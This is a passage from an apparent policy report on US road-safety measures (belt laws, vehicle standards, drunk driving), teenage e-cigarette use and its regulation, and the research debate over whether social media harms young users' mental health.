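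American laws worked less well than Britain's at first, partly because many allowed only secondary enforcement, which means police can ticket someone for an unworn belt only after stopping the car for another reason, such as speeding. Primary laws let police stop a car for an unworn belt alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reports in *Seat belts* that laws raise belt use most when police publicize their enforcement.

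It is unclear how much primary enforcement still matters. NHTSA reports belt use of over 92 percent in states with primary laws and 83 percent in other states, but does not give a year. Bankrate's *Seat belt safety* puts the 2023 rates at 92.0 and 91.3 percent, which would make the difference trivial. Both sources put belt use in primary-law states above 90 percent, which no publicity campaign came close to achieving. By 1990, voters in four states had repealed their belt laws by referendum, and New Hampshire still had no general belt law in 2024.

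Deaths fell by less than supporters of the laws had promised. Suppose a belt cuts its wearer's risk of dying by a fraction E, and use rises from u₁ to u₂. If all drivers are equally likely to crash, deaths are proportional to 1 − Eu, and the fractional fall in deaths is:

F = E(u₂ − u₁) / (1 − Eu₁)

If belts cut a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 41 percent, raising belt use from 20 to 40 percent should prevent 8.9 percent of drivers' deaths. But before the laws, unbelted drivers in Michigan had crash rates about 53 percent higher than belted ones, and a mild law mostly persuades the more careful of the unbelted drivers to buckle up. Science Serving Society calls this selective recruitment, and allowing for it reduces the expected fall to 6.7 percent. The laws typically covered less than half of all road users, so total deaths would drop by only about 3 percent, too little to notice in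 one state's yearly figures.

The same model gives a fall of about 17 percent when seat-belt use rises from 80 to 100 percent. The last people to buckle up are the most likely to crash, so a measure that reaches only people who are willing to wear a belt misses much of the benefit.

### Graduated licenses

A graduated license lets a beginner take on riskier driving in steps. Usually a teenager first drives with an adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally without special restrictions. The disappointing results from DeKalb County helped build support for graduated licensing.

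Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states over time. In states whose programs limited both night driving and passengers, the per-capita rate of fatal crashes was 26 percent lower among 16-year-old drivers than in states with no program, but 12 percent higher among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until 18, when most restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice. If so, part of the benefit at 16 was a delay in risk, although the two percentages cannot simply be subtracted because they apply to different numbers of crashes.

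*Mission Not Accomplished*, a report on teenage drivers, gives a 56 percent decline in fatal crashes for younger teenagers and 44 percent for older ones. The larger decline among younger teenagers is consistent with a benefit from restrictions on new drivers, but other changes affected both groups. Some places let graduates of driver education skip part of the restricted period. IIHS cites studies in which this exemption raised crash rates, as one would expect if the restrictions protected teenagers and the course did not.

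### The 1966 act and federal vehicle standards

In the 1950s Sidney Williams of the National Safety Council told Time that the driver was "hardest to get at", and that the car was easier to make safe than the road or the driver because a new model came out every year.

Congress moved toward Williams's view in 1966. The Highway Safety Act supported state programs, including driver education, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set minimum standards for new vehicles. The standards, the first of which took effect in 1968, cover features such as brakes, door locks, steering columns and belts. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply and do not need pre-market approval, which would require them to show evidence of safety before selling.

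Defects found later lead to recalls, which can take years to reach everyone. The largest recall covered more than 63 million Takata air bags. About five years after the government ordered it in 2015, nearly 16 million potentially defective bags had not been replaced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*.

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated for NHTSA how many people the technologies had saved. For every 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment, energy-absorbing steering columns would have prevented 12.1 percent of the deaths, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have prevented 42 percent of those, leaving 510, and frontal air bags 25.3 percent of the remainder, leaving about 381. Kahane applied the same method to actual deaths, checking what equipment each vehicle had and estimating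 how many more people would have died without it.

The result was 613,501 lives saved from 1960 through 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Vehicle technology cut the risk of death by 56 percent, and everything else, including roads, medicine and changes in who drove, cut it by 57 percent. Together they left about 19 percent of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43), which matches the 81 percent fall in occupant deaths per mile.

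Kahane's figures for vehicle safety partly reflect driver behavior because they include the effect of belt use. Their only abrupt improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws got millions of people to use the belts already in their cars. Manufacturers had supplied belts long before then, but the belts did not save many lives until laws required people to wear them.

Air bags need no action from the driver, so they rely more fully on vehicle design. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags have saved more than 50,000 lives. However, some early air bags injured or killed occupants, especially women and children, and engineers had to redesign them.

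NHTSA's more recent estimate is higher still, at over 860,000 deaths prevented by its standards from 1968 through 2019. That includes about 40,000 in 2019, when 36,355 people died on the roads. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) put the cost of the safety equipment over those years at $1.05 trillion, including fuel to carry the extra weight. They put the benefits at $3.7 trillion in money saved, or $17.3 trillion with a value placed on lost quality of life. They attributed 63 percent of the net benefit on the broader measure to the requirements and the rest to equipment that makers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA has a reason to overstate the benefits of its own rules, but even on the narrower measure, it would have to have overstated them more than threefold for the costs to exceed them.

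### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that federal standards had not reduced deaths. He reasoned that drivers accept some risk to save time, so if a padded dashboard or a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for them, they will drive faster. Pedestrians then face faster cars without any added protection. The idea is now called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

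Peltzman used data from before 1966 to predict death rates without the standards, then compared the predictions with actual rates through 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. Some of the figures suggested that occupant deaths had fallen while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal crashes had risen.

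The national totals show why Peltzman could reach this conclusion. Deaths per mile fell by about 2.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1965 and by about 2.6 percent a year from 1965 to 1972, so the standards had no visible effect on the trend. But the standards applied only to new cars, and many older cars were still on the road. Kahane estimates that by 1975 vehicle technology had cut the average occupant's risk by less than 10 percent from its 1955 level. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from no effect, and Peltzman's data ended before most of the benefit could appear. From 1972 to 1992 the rate fell by about 4.5 percent a year, though an oil crisis, a national speed limit and an aging population also contributed.

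Belt laws allowed a better test of Peltzman's theory because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that higher belt use reduced deaths among occupants. It did not significantly increase deaths among people outside the car, although Peltzman's theory predicts such an increase. Belt use saved fewer lives than NHTSA had claimed. Adams had argued in 1985 that belt laws failed to cut deaths because drivers took more risks, but selective recruitment can explain much of the shortfall without any driver changing speed, because the riskiest drivers are the least likely to start wearing belts.

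Kahane's totals can't show whether drivers offset safer cars by taking more risks, because they assume that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. Some drivers probably do take more risks when they are better protected, especially when they can feel the difference, as with better brakes. But deaths per mile have fallen 77 percent since 1966, which makes it much harder to believe that riskier driving cancelled out the entire benefit.

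### Drunk driving

Americans already disapproved of drunk driving in Gallup's 1939 poll, long before they did much about it. But some cities were strict early. In the 1950s Detroit jailed 827 drunk drivers in one year, and Time reported that accidents involving drunk drivers had fallen there by about 90 percent in twelve years, though it gave no comparison with other cities.

National change on drunk driving came mostly in the 1980s. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a repeat offender killed her 13-year-old daughter. The group campaigned for tougher penalties and made drunk driving shameful. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. According to Kahane, alcohol-impaired driving accounted for more than 40 percent of traffic deaths in 1984 and 31 percent in 2012.

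Those shares of the national totals imply that deaths involving impaired drivers fell by at least 41 percent, from at least about 17,750 to about 10,500. Other traffic deaths fell by at most 12 percent. Safer cars, better roads and faster ambulances should have reduced both kinds of death, so something specific to drinking probably prevented about 5,000 deaths a year by 2012. Part of that reduction may have come from women, who seldom drive drunk, doing more of the driving.

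Separating the effects of laws from those of norms is harder. Researchers can estimate a law's effect by comparing states that adopted it at different times, but norms have no adoption date. Laws and norms also strengthen each other. People who disapprove of drunk driving vote for penalties, and an arrest gives a driver's friends another reason to take away the keys.

One experiment varied a social message while the law stayed the same. In *Does Product Placement Change Television Viewers' Social Behavior?*, researchers worked with the writers of three Spanish-language soap operas to place scenes about drunk driving and other subjects in randomly chosen periods. The outcomes they measured included the number of Hispanic motorists arrested for drunk driving each day. None of the scenes had large or lasting effects on behavior. A few scenes are a weak substitute for years of pressure from friends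 and family, so the result is stronger evidence against brief persuasion than against the influence of norms.

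## E-cigarettes and teenagers

The federal government regulated e-cigarettes within about a decade, much sooner than it regulated cars, but teenagers took up the product faster than regulators acted. An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. E-cigarettes went on sale in the United States in about 2007. In 2011, 1.5 percent of high school students had used one in the past month. That share rose to 27.5 percent in 2019 and had fallen to 7.8 percent by 2024. Researchers still disagree about what caused the fall, because several restrictions, a health scare and a pandemic all came within about a year of the peak.

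### Two series and a changing survey

These figures come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run in schools. A student who vaped on at least one of the past 30 days counts as a current user. Officials publish one series for high schools and another that also includes middle schools, where fewer students vape.

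| Year | High school (%) | Middle and high school combined (%) | How students answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5 | 1.1 | On paper, in class |
| 2017 | 11.7 | 8.1 | On paper, in class |
| 2019 | 27.5 | 20.0 | On tablets, in class |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 13.1 | On tablets, until schools closed |
| 2021 | 11.3 | 7.6 | Online, in class or at home |
| 2022 | 14.1 | 9.4 | Online |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 7.7 | Online |
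| 2024 | 7.8 | 5.9 | Online |
| 2025 | 7.1 | 5.2 | Online |

Use fell by about 74 percent between 2019 and 2025 in each of the two series. Comparing 27.5 percent for 2019 with 5.2 percent for 2025 exaggerates the decline because the figures come from different series.

Students filled in the survey on paper in 2011, and the response rate was 72.7 percent, according to *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Gentzke and colleagues, 2018). *Tobacco Product Use and Associated Factors Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Gentzke and colleagues, 2019) reports that the survey moved to tablets in 2019, the year of the peak. Tablets did not create the surge, because 20.8 percent of high school students had already reported vaping in the 2018 paper survey.

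*Nicotine and tobacco product use among US middle and high school students* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that response rates then fell to 33.4 percent in 2024 and 29.7 percent in 2025. If students who vape are more likely to skip the survey, the published figures overstate the decline. But for high school use to have stayed at 27.5 percent in 2024, about 37 percent of nonrespondents must have vaped, nearly five times the rate among respondents.

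The 2021 figure is the least reliable. Many students answered the survey at home during the pandemic, and Park-Lee, Ren and colleagues (2021) warn in *Notes from the Field* against comparing that year with earlier ones. *Tobacco Product Use and Associated Factors Among Middle and High School Students*, the full report for 2021, found that 11.7 percent of students who answered at school reported using some tobacco product, compared with 6.9 percent of those who answered elsewhere. Students at home may have worried that a parent would see the screen or had fewer chances to vape. The apparent rebound in 2022 could largely reflect the return to classrooms.

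Other surveys show higher levels. *Tobacco Product Use Among High School Students* (Creamer, Everett Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that 32.7 percent of high school students vaped in 2019, based on the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey. *Nicotine Pouch and E-Cigarette Use and Co-Use Among US Youths* reports that 11.8 percent of 10th and 12th graders vaped in 2024. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey also recorded an earlier dip in teenage vaping, between 2015 and 2017 (Dave, Krishna and colleagues, 2025, *Are E-Cigarette Taxes Losing their Bite?*), but vaping later rose again.

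### How sales ran ahead of regulation

The FDA first treated e-cigarettes as unapproved drug-delivery devices and stopped shipments at the border, and importers sued. In December 2010, a federal appeals court ruled in *Sottera v. FDA* that the agency could regulate e-cigarettes as drugs or medical devices only if sellers claimed a therapeutic benefit, such as treating nicotine addiction. Otherwise, e-cigarettes made with nicotine from tobacco were tobacco products under a 2009 law.

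That law automatically covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. To regulate anything else, the FDA had to issue a rule "deeming" it a tobacco product, and it did not finish that rule until May 2016. For more than five years after the ruling, some states set age limits, but no federal safety rule covered e-cigarettes. By 2014, students used e-cigarettes more than any other tobacco product.

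The deeming rule took effect in August 2016. It banned sales to anyone under 18 and required pre-market approval, but makers could keep selling products already on the market while they prepared applications, due in August 2018. In 2017 the FDA postponed that deadline to August 2022. It wanted time to write clearer standards, and wanted smokers to have alternatives while it considered limiting the nicotine in cigarettes. Pediatricians and health groups sued. In May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled the extension unlawful, and in July gave makers ten months to apply. The deadline then moved to September 2020 because of the pandemic.

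High school use more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, but the extension probably contributed less to that rise than the dates suggest. Under the original schedule, makers who applied on time could have kept selling for another year during the review, until August 2019. The most popular brand could therefore have stayed in shops until after the 2019 survey. The delay between the court ruling and the deeming rule was longer.

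The FDA eventually rejected more than 99 percent of the applications, according to *The youth 'vaping epidemic' is over*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that considers the agency too strict. By May 2026 the FDA had authorized 45 products, but shops kept selling thousands of unauthorized ones.

### What Juul changed

Juul went on sale in 2015. Earlier e-cigarettes mostly used free-base nicotine, which is alkaline and harsh to inhale at high strength. Juul's makers added benzoic acid, which turns the nicotine into a salt and makes the aerosol smoother. This let them sell a liquid with 5 percent nicotine, while many competing liquids had 2 percent or less. According to the company, one pod held about as much nicotine as a pack of cigarettes.

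Juul's quick, smooth nicotine delivery made it a better substitute for cigarettes for smokers. It also spared teenagers who had never smoked the coughing and throat irritation that might have discouraged them from continuing. The device looked like a USB stick and gave off little vapor, so students could use it at school.

The launch campaign used young-looking models against bright backgrounds, parties with free samples and heavy promotion on social media. Sales were modest at first, then rose about sevenfold between 2016 and 2017. Competitors copied the nicotine salts, and Dave and colleagues cite studies showing that the average nicotine content of e-cigarettes kept rising.

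Users' knowledge did not keep up with the spread of e-cigarettes. In a 2017 survey of people aged 15 to 24 by Truth Initiative, an anti-tobacco group, 63 percent of recent Juul users did not know that the product always contains nicotine. Wang and colleagues report that in 2019, 28.2 percent of students thought occasional vaping did little or no harm, compared with 9.5 percent for occasional smoking. The most common reasons students gave for trying e-cigarettes were curiosity (55.3 percent), a friend or relative who used them (30.8 percent) and the flavors (22.4 percent).

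Juul later paid about $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenage use, according to *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (Perrone, 2026). In 2019 it dropped mango, mint, creme and other flavors, which had brought in most of its sales and which teenagers preferred.

### What started the fall

High school e-cigarette use fell from 27.5 percent in the 2019 survey to 19.6 percent in the 2020 survey (Gentzke, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*). Students answered the 2020 survey between mid-January and mid-March, mostly before schools closed, so the pandemic cannot explain this first drop. The deadline for makers' applications was still months away, and Congress had raised the tobacco purchase age to 21 only in December 2019 (Fortune, 2026). The causes that fit the timing are the lung-injury outbreak, the advertising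 campaigns that began in 2018, and Juul's withdrawal of its popular flavors.

In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began admitting people, many of them young, with severe lung injuries after vaping. More than 2,800 went to hospital and 68 died. Investigators eventually implicated black-market products containing THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, and not ordinary nicotine e-cigarettes. By then, news sites had published nearly 20,000 articles, many of which described vaping in general as the danger.

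UC San Diego's *Anti-Vaping Advertisements and Lung Injury News Coverage Helped Reverse Trend* describes two large surveys of California students in grades 8, 10 and 12. The first was done before the anti-vaping campaigns and the lung injury outbreak, and the second during the school year when news of the outbreak broke.

| Measure | 2017–18 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Students surveyed | over 117,000 | over 143,000 |
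| Current vapers who tried to quit in the past year | 28.8% | 53.2% |
| Current vapers who intended to quit | 56.9% | 79.1% |
| Students who had never vaped but were open to trying | 30.3% | 25.7% |

Students who had seen anti-vaping advertisements were more likely to have tried to quit, as were students who had heard of the outbreak, and having heard of the outbreak was the stronger predictor. Students who had never vaped were less open to trying it if they had heard of the outbreak, but not if they had seen the advertisements. The two national campaigns together cost more than $100 million a year.

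Worried students may pay more attention to frightening news, so part of the association could run from worry to awareness. Many attempts to quit fail. Still, the increase in quit attempts is very large for two years, and it matches the sharp national drop in use.

Most of the teenagers who knew of the outbreak wrongly blamed nicotine. Some would have had less reason to quit if they had understood the cause, so the mistake probably protected them. The same belief can harm adult smokers if it convinces them that switching to e-cigarettes is pointless. Reason Foundation notes that most adults now wrongly think nicotine vaping is at least as dangerous as smoking.

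Advertising may have done more in later years. The FDA's campaign, "The Real Cost", kept an estimated 444,252 young people from starting to vape between 2023 and 2024, according to an evaluation reported by the trade magazine RT. The estimate is less precise than its six digits suggest. Researchers followed the same young people over time and compared those who had seen the advertisements more or less often. This design is better than a single survey, but the researchers did not assign the advertisements at random, unlike those who ran the cable-television trial that found no effect on seat-belt use. The FDA says the campaign reaches about 90 percent of teenagers, which leaves few unexposed teenagers for comparison.

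### Age limits, flavor bans and the pandemic

Most high school students were too young to buy e-cigarettes even under the old limit of 18. Raising it to 21 could still help, because 18-year-old seniors could no longer legally buy e-cigarettes to use themselves or share with younger friends. Reason Foundation gives the higher age limit some of the credit for the decline, along with parents, teachers and changing fashion. But Dave and colleagues point out that age limits also push teenagers toward friends and illegal sellers, whom regulators find harder to reach.

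The evidence for flavor restrictions is stronger, though the measured effect is small. UC San Diego (2026) describes a study of 2,805,708 California students in grades 7, 9 and 11, surveyed between 2017 and 2022. Current vaping was 6.2 percent in cities and counties with a ban on sales of flavored tobacco products and 7.7 percent elsewhere. Because places that pass bans may have had less vaping to begin with, the researchers also compared how use changed after each ban with changes over the same years in places without one. The largest declines came four years after a ban began, perhaps because many local governments tightened their rules and enforcement over time.

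A gap of 1.5 percentage points is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the national fall of about 20 points, which happened while flavored products remained easy to buy. In 2025, 90 percent of students who vaped used flavored products. Bentley (2026), in *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows*, concludes that bans are unnecessary. The national fall does show that teenage use can drop without a complete ban, but it doesn't show that bans have no effect of their own.

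National enforcement mostly changed which products teenagers used. In early 2020 the FDA began acting against flavored cartridges, the type Juul had popularized, but gave disposable devices a lower priority. The share of high school vapers using disposables rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020. The agency later targeted Elf Bar, a disposable brand, with import alerts, more than 1,000 warning letters and 240 fines. Elf Bar's share of young vapers fell from 56.7 percent in 2023 to 36.1 percent in 2024, according to the FDA's *Youth E-Cigarette Use Drops to Lowest Level in a Decade*. In 2025, 61.1 percent of young vapers reported using another disposable, Geek Bar. Total use kept falling, so some teenagers who lost a favorite brand did not replace it.

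The pandemic probably helped reduce teenage vaping from the spring of 2020. In a survey that Dave and colleagues cite, most underage vapers who had cut down gave as reasons supervision at home, trouble getting e-cigarettes and a wish to protect their lungs. Use stayed well below its earlier level after classrooms reopened, which suggests that school closures had not merely interrupted a habit that students learn from one another. It was 14.1 percent in 2022, about half the 2019 level, and Birdsey, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Tobacco Product Use Among U.S. Middle and High School Students*, found that it fell to 10.0 percent a year later.

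### England

UC San Diego notes that England had no similar reversal. In England's official school survey, 6 percent of pupils aged 11 to 15 vaped in 2018 and 9 percent in both 2021 and 2023. England capped nicotine strength at 2 percent, less than half of Juul's, and never had a surge like the American one. But its rate is now higher than the 5.2 percent among American students in 2025, even though the American survey includes older teenagers, who vape more.

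Cheap flavored disposables spread in both England and the United States, so their arrival alone cannot explain why the trends differed. England kept its purchase age at 18, and its health officials told the public that the American lung injuries came from illicit products and continued to recommend e-cigarettes to smokers. This fits the view that the lung-injury scare mattered in the United States, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

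### Why later taxes did less

By November 2025, 33 states and the District of Columbia taxed e-cigarettes, at rates from less than ten cents to more than three dollars per milliliter of liquid. A pod typically holds about one milliliter. Dave and colleagues asked whether these taxes still reduced teenage vaping as much as they once had.

They compared changes in vaping in states that raised taxes with changes over the same years in states that did not. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all states equally, such as national news. They also adjusted for other tobacco policies, unemployment and the severity of the pandemic.

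In state surveys from 2015 to 2019, a tax increase of $1 per milliliter reduced the share of students who vaped by 5.7 percentage points. Adding surveys through 2023 lowered the estimate to 2.4 points. This second estimate averages the early and late years, so the effect after 2019 was probably even smaller.

The tax's effect also shrank relative to the number of users, from a cut of about 28 percent to about 12 percent. Fewer students vaped, which limited how many percentage points a tax could remove, but that explains only part of the drop. Two other surveys showed the same pattern with less certainty. In one, the estimated effect fell from 2.9 percentage points to less than one, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

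Their main explanation is that the users changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students vape, of whom 80 are casual users and 20 are dependent on nicotine. A tax makes 30 percent of the casual users quit but only 5 percent of the dependent ones, so 25 students quit. Some years later, after news stories and age limits have put off most casual users, 20 casual and 20 dependent users remain. The same tax now makes 7 of the 40 quit, or 17.5 percent. Its proportional effect is almost a third smaller, even though nobody has become less sensitive to price.

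The data fit this account. Among students who vape, the share who vape on at least 20 days a month has grown, and so has the share who also use marijuana. Dave and colleagues combined frequent vaping, marijuana use and drinking into a risk index, and found that before 2020 taxes had less effect on vaping by high-risk students. When they looked only at high-risk users and non-users, the effect was modest and barely changed over time. They call this analysis exploratory because taxes may themselves influence who ends up in the high-risk group. They also found some support for a second explanation, that more teenagers get e-cigarettes from friends and avoid paying the tax directly.

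Sun and colleagues found that 27 percent of students who vaped in 2025, or roughly 390,000 people, did so every day. Many of them may need help quitting more than they need another reason to quit. Seat-belt laws ran into a similar problem, since careful drivers buckled up first and those who remained unbelted were less careful.

The research center behind the study has received grants from the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market causes, and from the James Hervey Johnson Charitable Educational Trust. Joseph Sabia, one of the authors, also had a grant from Global Action to End Smoking. The cigarette maker Philip Morris International funded that organization when it was called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The paper states that Global Action had no part in the work. The University of Kentucky's Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise also supported two of the authors.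 These funders might welcome evidence against taxes, but the paper also reports that early taxes worked well, and other researchers can check the results against the same surveys.

### Smokers who switch

Cigarettes kill about 480,000 Americans a year, and more than 25 million still smoke. A measure that keeps teenagers from vaping could therefore lead to more deaths if it also keeps adults smoking. A Cochrane review updated in 2024 found that about four more smokers in every hundred quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with patches or gum. E-cigarettes harm the lungs and heart too, but the evidence so far suggests that cigarettes are considerably worse.

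The size of the difference is uncertain. FDA officials estimated in the *Director's Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026) that one brand carries 1.4 to 10 percent of the lifetime cancer risk of cigarettes, or roughly 286 to 2,000 cases per 100,000 users. Together, these figures imply about 20,000 cases per 100,000 smokers, but the summary gives 10,000, which would make the range about 3 to 20 percent.

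Several studies find that restrictions on e-cigarettes increase smoking. Dave and colleagues describe two studies of taxes. Abouk and colleagues (2023) found that a one-dollar tax reduced teenage vaping by 2 to 7 percentage points and raised teenage smoking by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Friedman and Pesko (2022) found that among people aged 18 to 25, vaping fell by 2 to 3 points and smoking rose by 3 to 4. The second result is hard to explain by switching alone, because smoking rose more than vaping fell. Other studies found similar shifts toward cigarettes after governments limited flavored e-cigarettes or set minimum purchase ages.

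The large California study found no increase in smoking. California's strict tobacco laws and small number of young smokers may explain part of the disagreement between studies. The type of restriction also matters. Many of the local bans covered flavored tobacco generally, including menthol cigarettes, while a tax or flavor limit on e-cigarettes alone makes cigarettes relatively more attractive. The evidence varies even among the tax studies, and Dave and colleagues note that the shift to cigarettes looks weaker in the state surveys alone.

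National figures show no large-scale return to cigarettes among teenagers. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 15.8 percent in 2011 to 7.6 percent in 2017, while vaping was growing, and to about 2 percent by 2025, after vaping had fallen sharply. Smoking might have fallen even faster without the restrictions, but by then it was already too low to fall much further.

Based on the figures from Abouk and colleagues, an e-cigarette tax leads between four and five teenagers to stop vaping for each one who smokes instead. The tax therefore reduces total harm only if smoking is less than four or five times as harmful as vaping. The FDA's cancer estimates put that ratio at five or more, so the tax could do net harm if the new smokers kept smoking for years. The case for the tax would be much stronger if most of them only tried a few cigarettes, but surveys of past-month use can't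 show which happened.

### Flavored products with built-in age checks

In May 2026 the FDA authorized its first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, mango and blueberry pods from a small company called Glas, along with two menthol versions. Because flavors attract teenagers, the agency had long required companies to show that flavored products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did. Glas could not show that. In a three-month trial, 12 to 18 percent of smokers switched completely, with no significant difference between flavors. The FDA compared these rates with the fewer than 6 percent of smokers who quit largely on their own over 6 to 12 months, but a shorter trial that supplies the products is likely to produce higher rates.

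The FDA accepted the flavors because the device stays locked until its owner proves in a phone app, with government identification, that they are at least 21. The device must then stay within about ten meters of that phone, and it locks if the two are apart for more than an hour. According to the FDA, the app also runs random biometric checks on who is using the device. Encryption in the pods lets the device reject counterfeits.

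In company tests, none of 43 people under 21 managed to activate the device, while 83 to 96 percent of 120 older adults did. With so few people under 21, that result is consistent with a lock that fails to stop up to about 7 percent of underage users. The tests also had young people try to unlock the device themselves, but many teenagers get e-cigarettes from someone older. An older friend in the same room could lend them an unlocked one, at least until the next check. The FDA acknowledged it did not know how well the lock would work outside a study, and ordered the company to limit its advertising and report on underage use.

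ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that health groups and members of Congress condemned the decision. The FDA's explanation was six pages long, compared with more than 90 for Juul's menthol product a year earlier, and the agency published it over a month late. In August the FDA also authorized a new Juul device in tobacco and menthol flavors. Its age check is optional, so the check protects teenagers only if the owner turns it on.

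Perrone notes that teenagers who vape mostly use unauthorized disposables from China. Those devices work without identification, so built-in checks can do little about current teenage use unless enforcement makes the devices scarce. But policy has partly loosened. Guidelines issued in May 2026 let companies sell certain nicotine products before the FDA has fully reviewed them, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Pediatricians, health groups and parents have sued to stop the policy, as Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports.

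### The four dates for e-cigarettes

| Date | Year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Common use | 2014 | More than one in ten high school students vaped in the past month |
| Documented harm | 2016 | Surgeon General's report on e-cigarettes and young people |
| First binding national rule | 2016 | FDA's deeming rule took effect |
| Decline | 2020 | First survey in the lasting fall in high school use |

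The first national rule on e-cigarettes came only two years after their use became common, compared with more than four decades for cars. Yet high school use more than doubled after the rule took effect. Teenagers could get around the age limit, and the requirement for pre-market approval had little force until September 2020, when use had already begun to decline.

The date for documented harm refers to nicotine addiction and short-term effects. Diseases that take decades to develop could not have appeared yet, because the students who vaped at the 2019 peak are still in their late teens and twenties.

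## Social media, young users and online misinformation

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has harmed most of its young users, whereas nobody seriously doubts that car crashes kill people or that nicotine is addictive. Governments have started to restrict social media anyway. They also face a separate problem among adults, many of whom began getting news from these platforms without much practice in telling reliable stories from false ones.

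### Adoption and the age limit of 13

In 2005, 7 percent of American adults used social networking sites, according to Pew Research Center (2015). The share reached 25 percent in 2008, 50 percent in 2011 and 65 percent in 2015. Pew now asks about each platform separately. In the first half of 2025, it surveyed 5,022 adults and found that 84 percent used YouTube, 71 percent Facebook and 50 percent Instagram. These figures don't continue the earlier series, which left out video sites.

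Teenagers adopted social media sooner. In a Pew survey from late 2006, 55 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 who went online used social networking sites, and by 2012 the share was 81 percent. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 95 percent of those aged 13 to 17 have used some platform, and that more than a third say they are on social media "almost constantly".

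The first national rule, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, unusually came before the product. Congress passed it in 1998, and it took effect in April 2000, nearly four years before Facebook launched. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers sites aimed at children and any other site whose operator actually knows a user is that young. Most platforms avoided the expense of getting consent by barring under-13s in their terms of service and asking new users for a date of birth, which a child could falsify.

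Thirteen became the usual minimum age for social media because of a law about data. Congress had not studied how feeds or notifications affect a 13-year-old, since neither existed in its modern form. Many parents didn't treat the limit as a safety norm either. In a 2011 survey of American parents by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and most of these parents had helped create it.

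### The dispute over teenage depression

Two American psychologists, Jean Twenge in *iGen* (2017) and Jonathan Haidt in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), made the best-known case that social media harms young users. They start from a sharp decline in teenagers' mental health. In a federal household survey, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8 percent in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2021, with girls worse affected than boys. Smartphones spread among teenagers in the early 2010s, and teenagers' mental health also declined in several other English-speaking countries.

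Haidt argues that a childhood spent on phones reduces children's sleep, attention and time with friends, and that apps are designed to be hard to stop using. He also thinks parents struggle to act alone, because a child kept off Instagram may be isolated when the other children are all on it. He therefore wants shared norms, including no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16 and schools without phones.

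Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* in 2024 that the research does not support Haidt's central claim. Most studies measure social media use and mental health in the same people and find weak associations, which could arise because unhappy teenagers go online more. Odgers worries that blaming phones distracts from other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and the opioid epidemic.

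Some of the recorded rise in distress may also come from better detection. Corredor-Waldron and Currie found that suicide-related hospital visits by young people in New Jersey jumped when officials recommended more screening and when hospitals changed how they coded diagnoses. Better detection can't explain the 57 percent rise in the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 between 2007 and 2018, but that rise began before most teenagers had smartphones.

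Much of the debate is about how to interpret a small statistical association. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Earlier researchers could choose among many reasonable ways to measure technology use and well-being, so Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of versions of the analysis. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, and its negative association with well-being was only slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

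Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. They said that when girls' social media use is analysed separately, the link is several times stronger and the heaviest users are two or three times as likely to be depressed as light users.

The two descriptions can both be true. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of teenagers use social media heavily, and that 20 percent of them are depressed, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.12, so heavy use explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in depression. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for one-sixth of all depression in the group. That would be a serious public health problem, but the effect would be much too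 small to explain a rise in depression from 8 percent to 20 percent.

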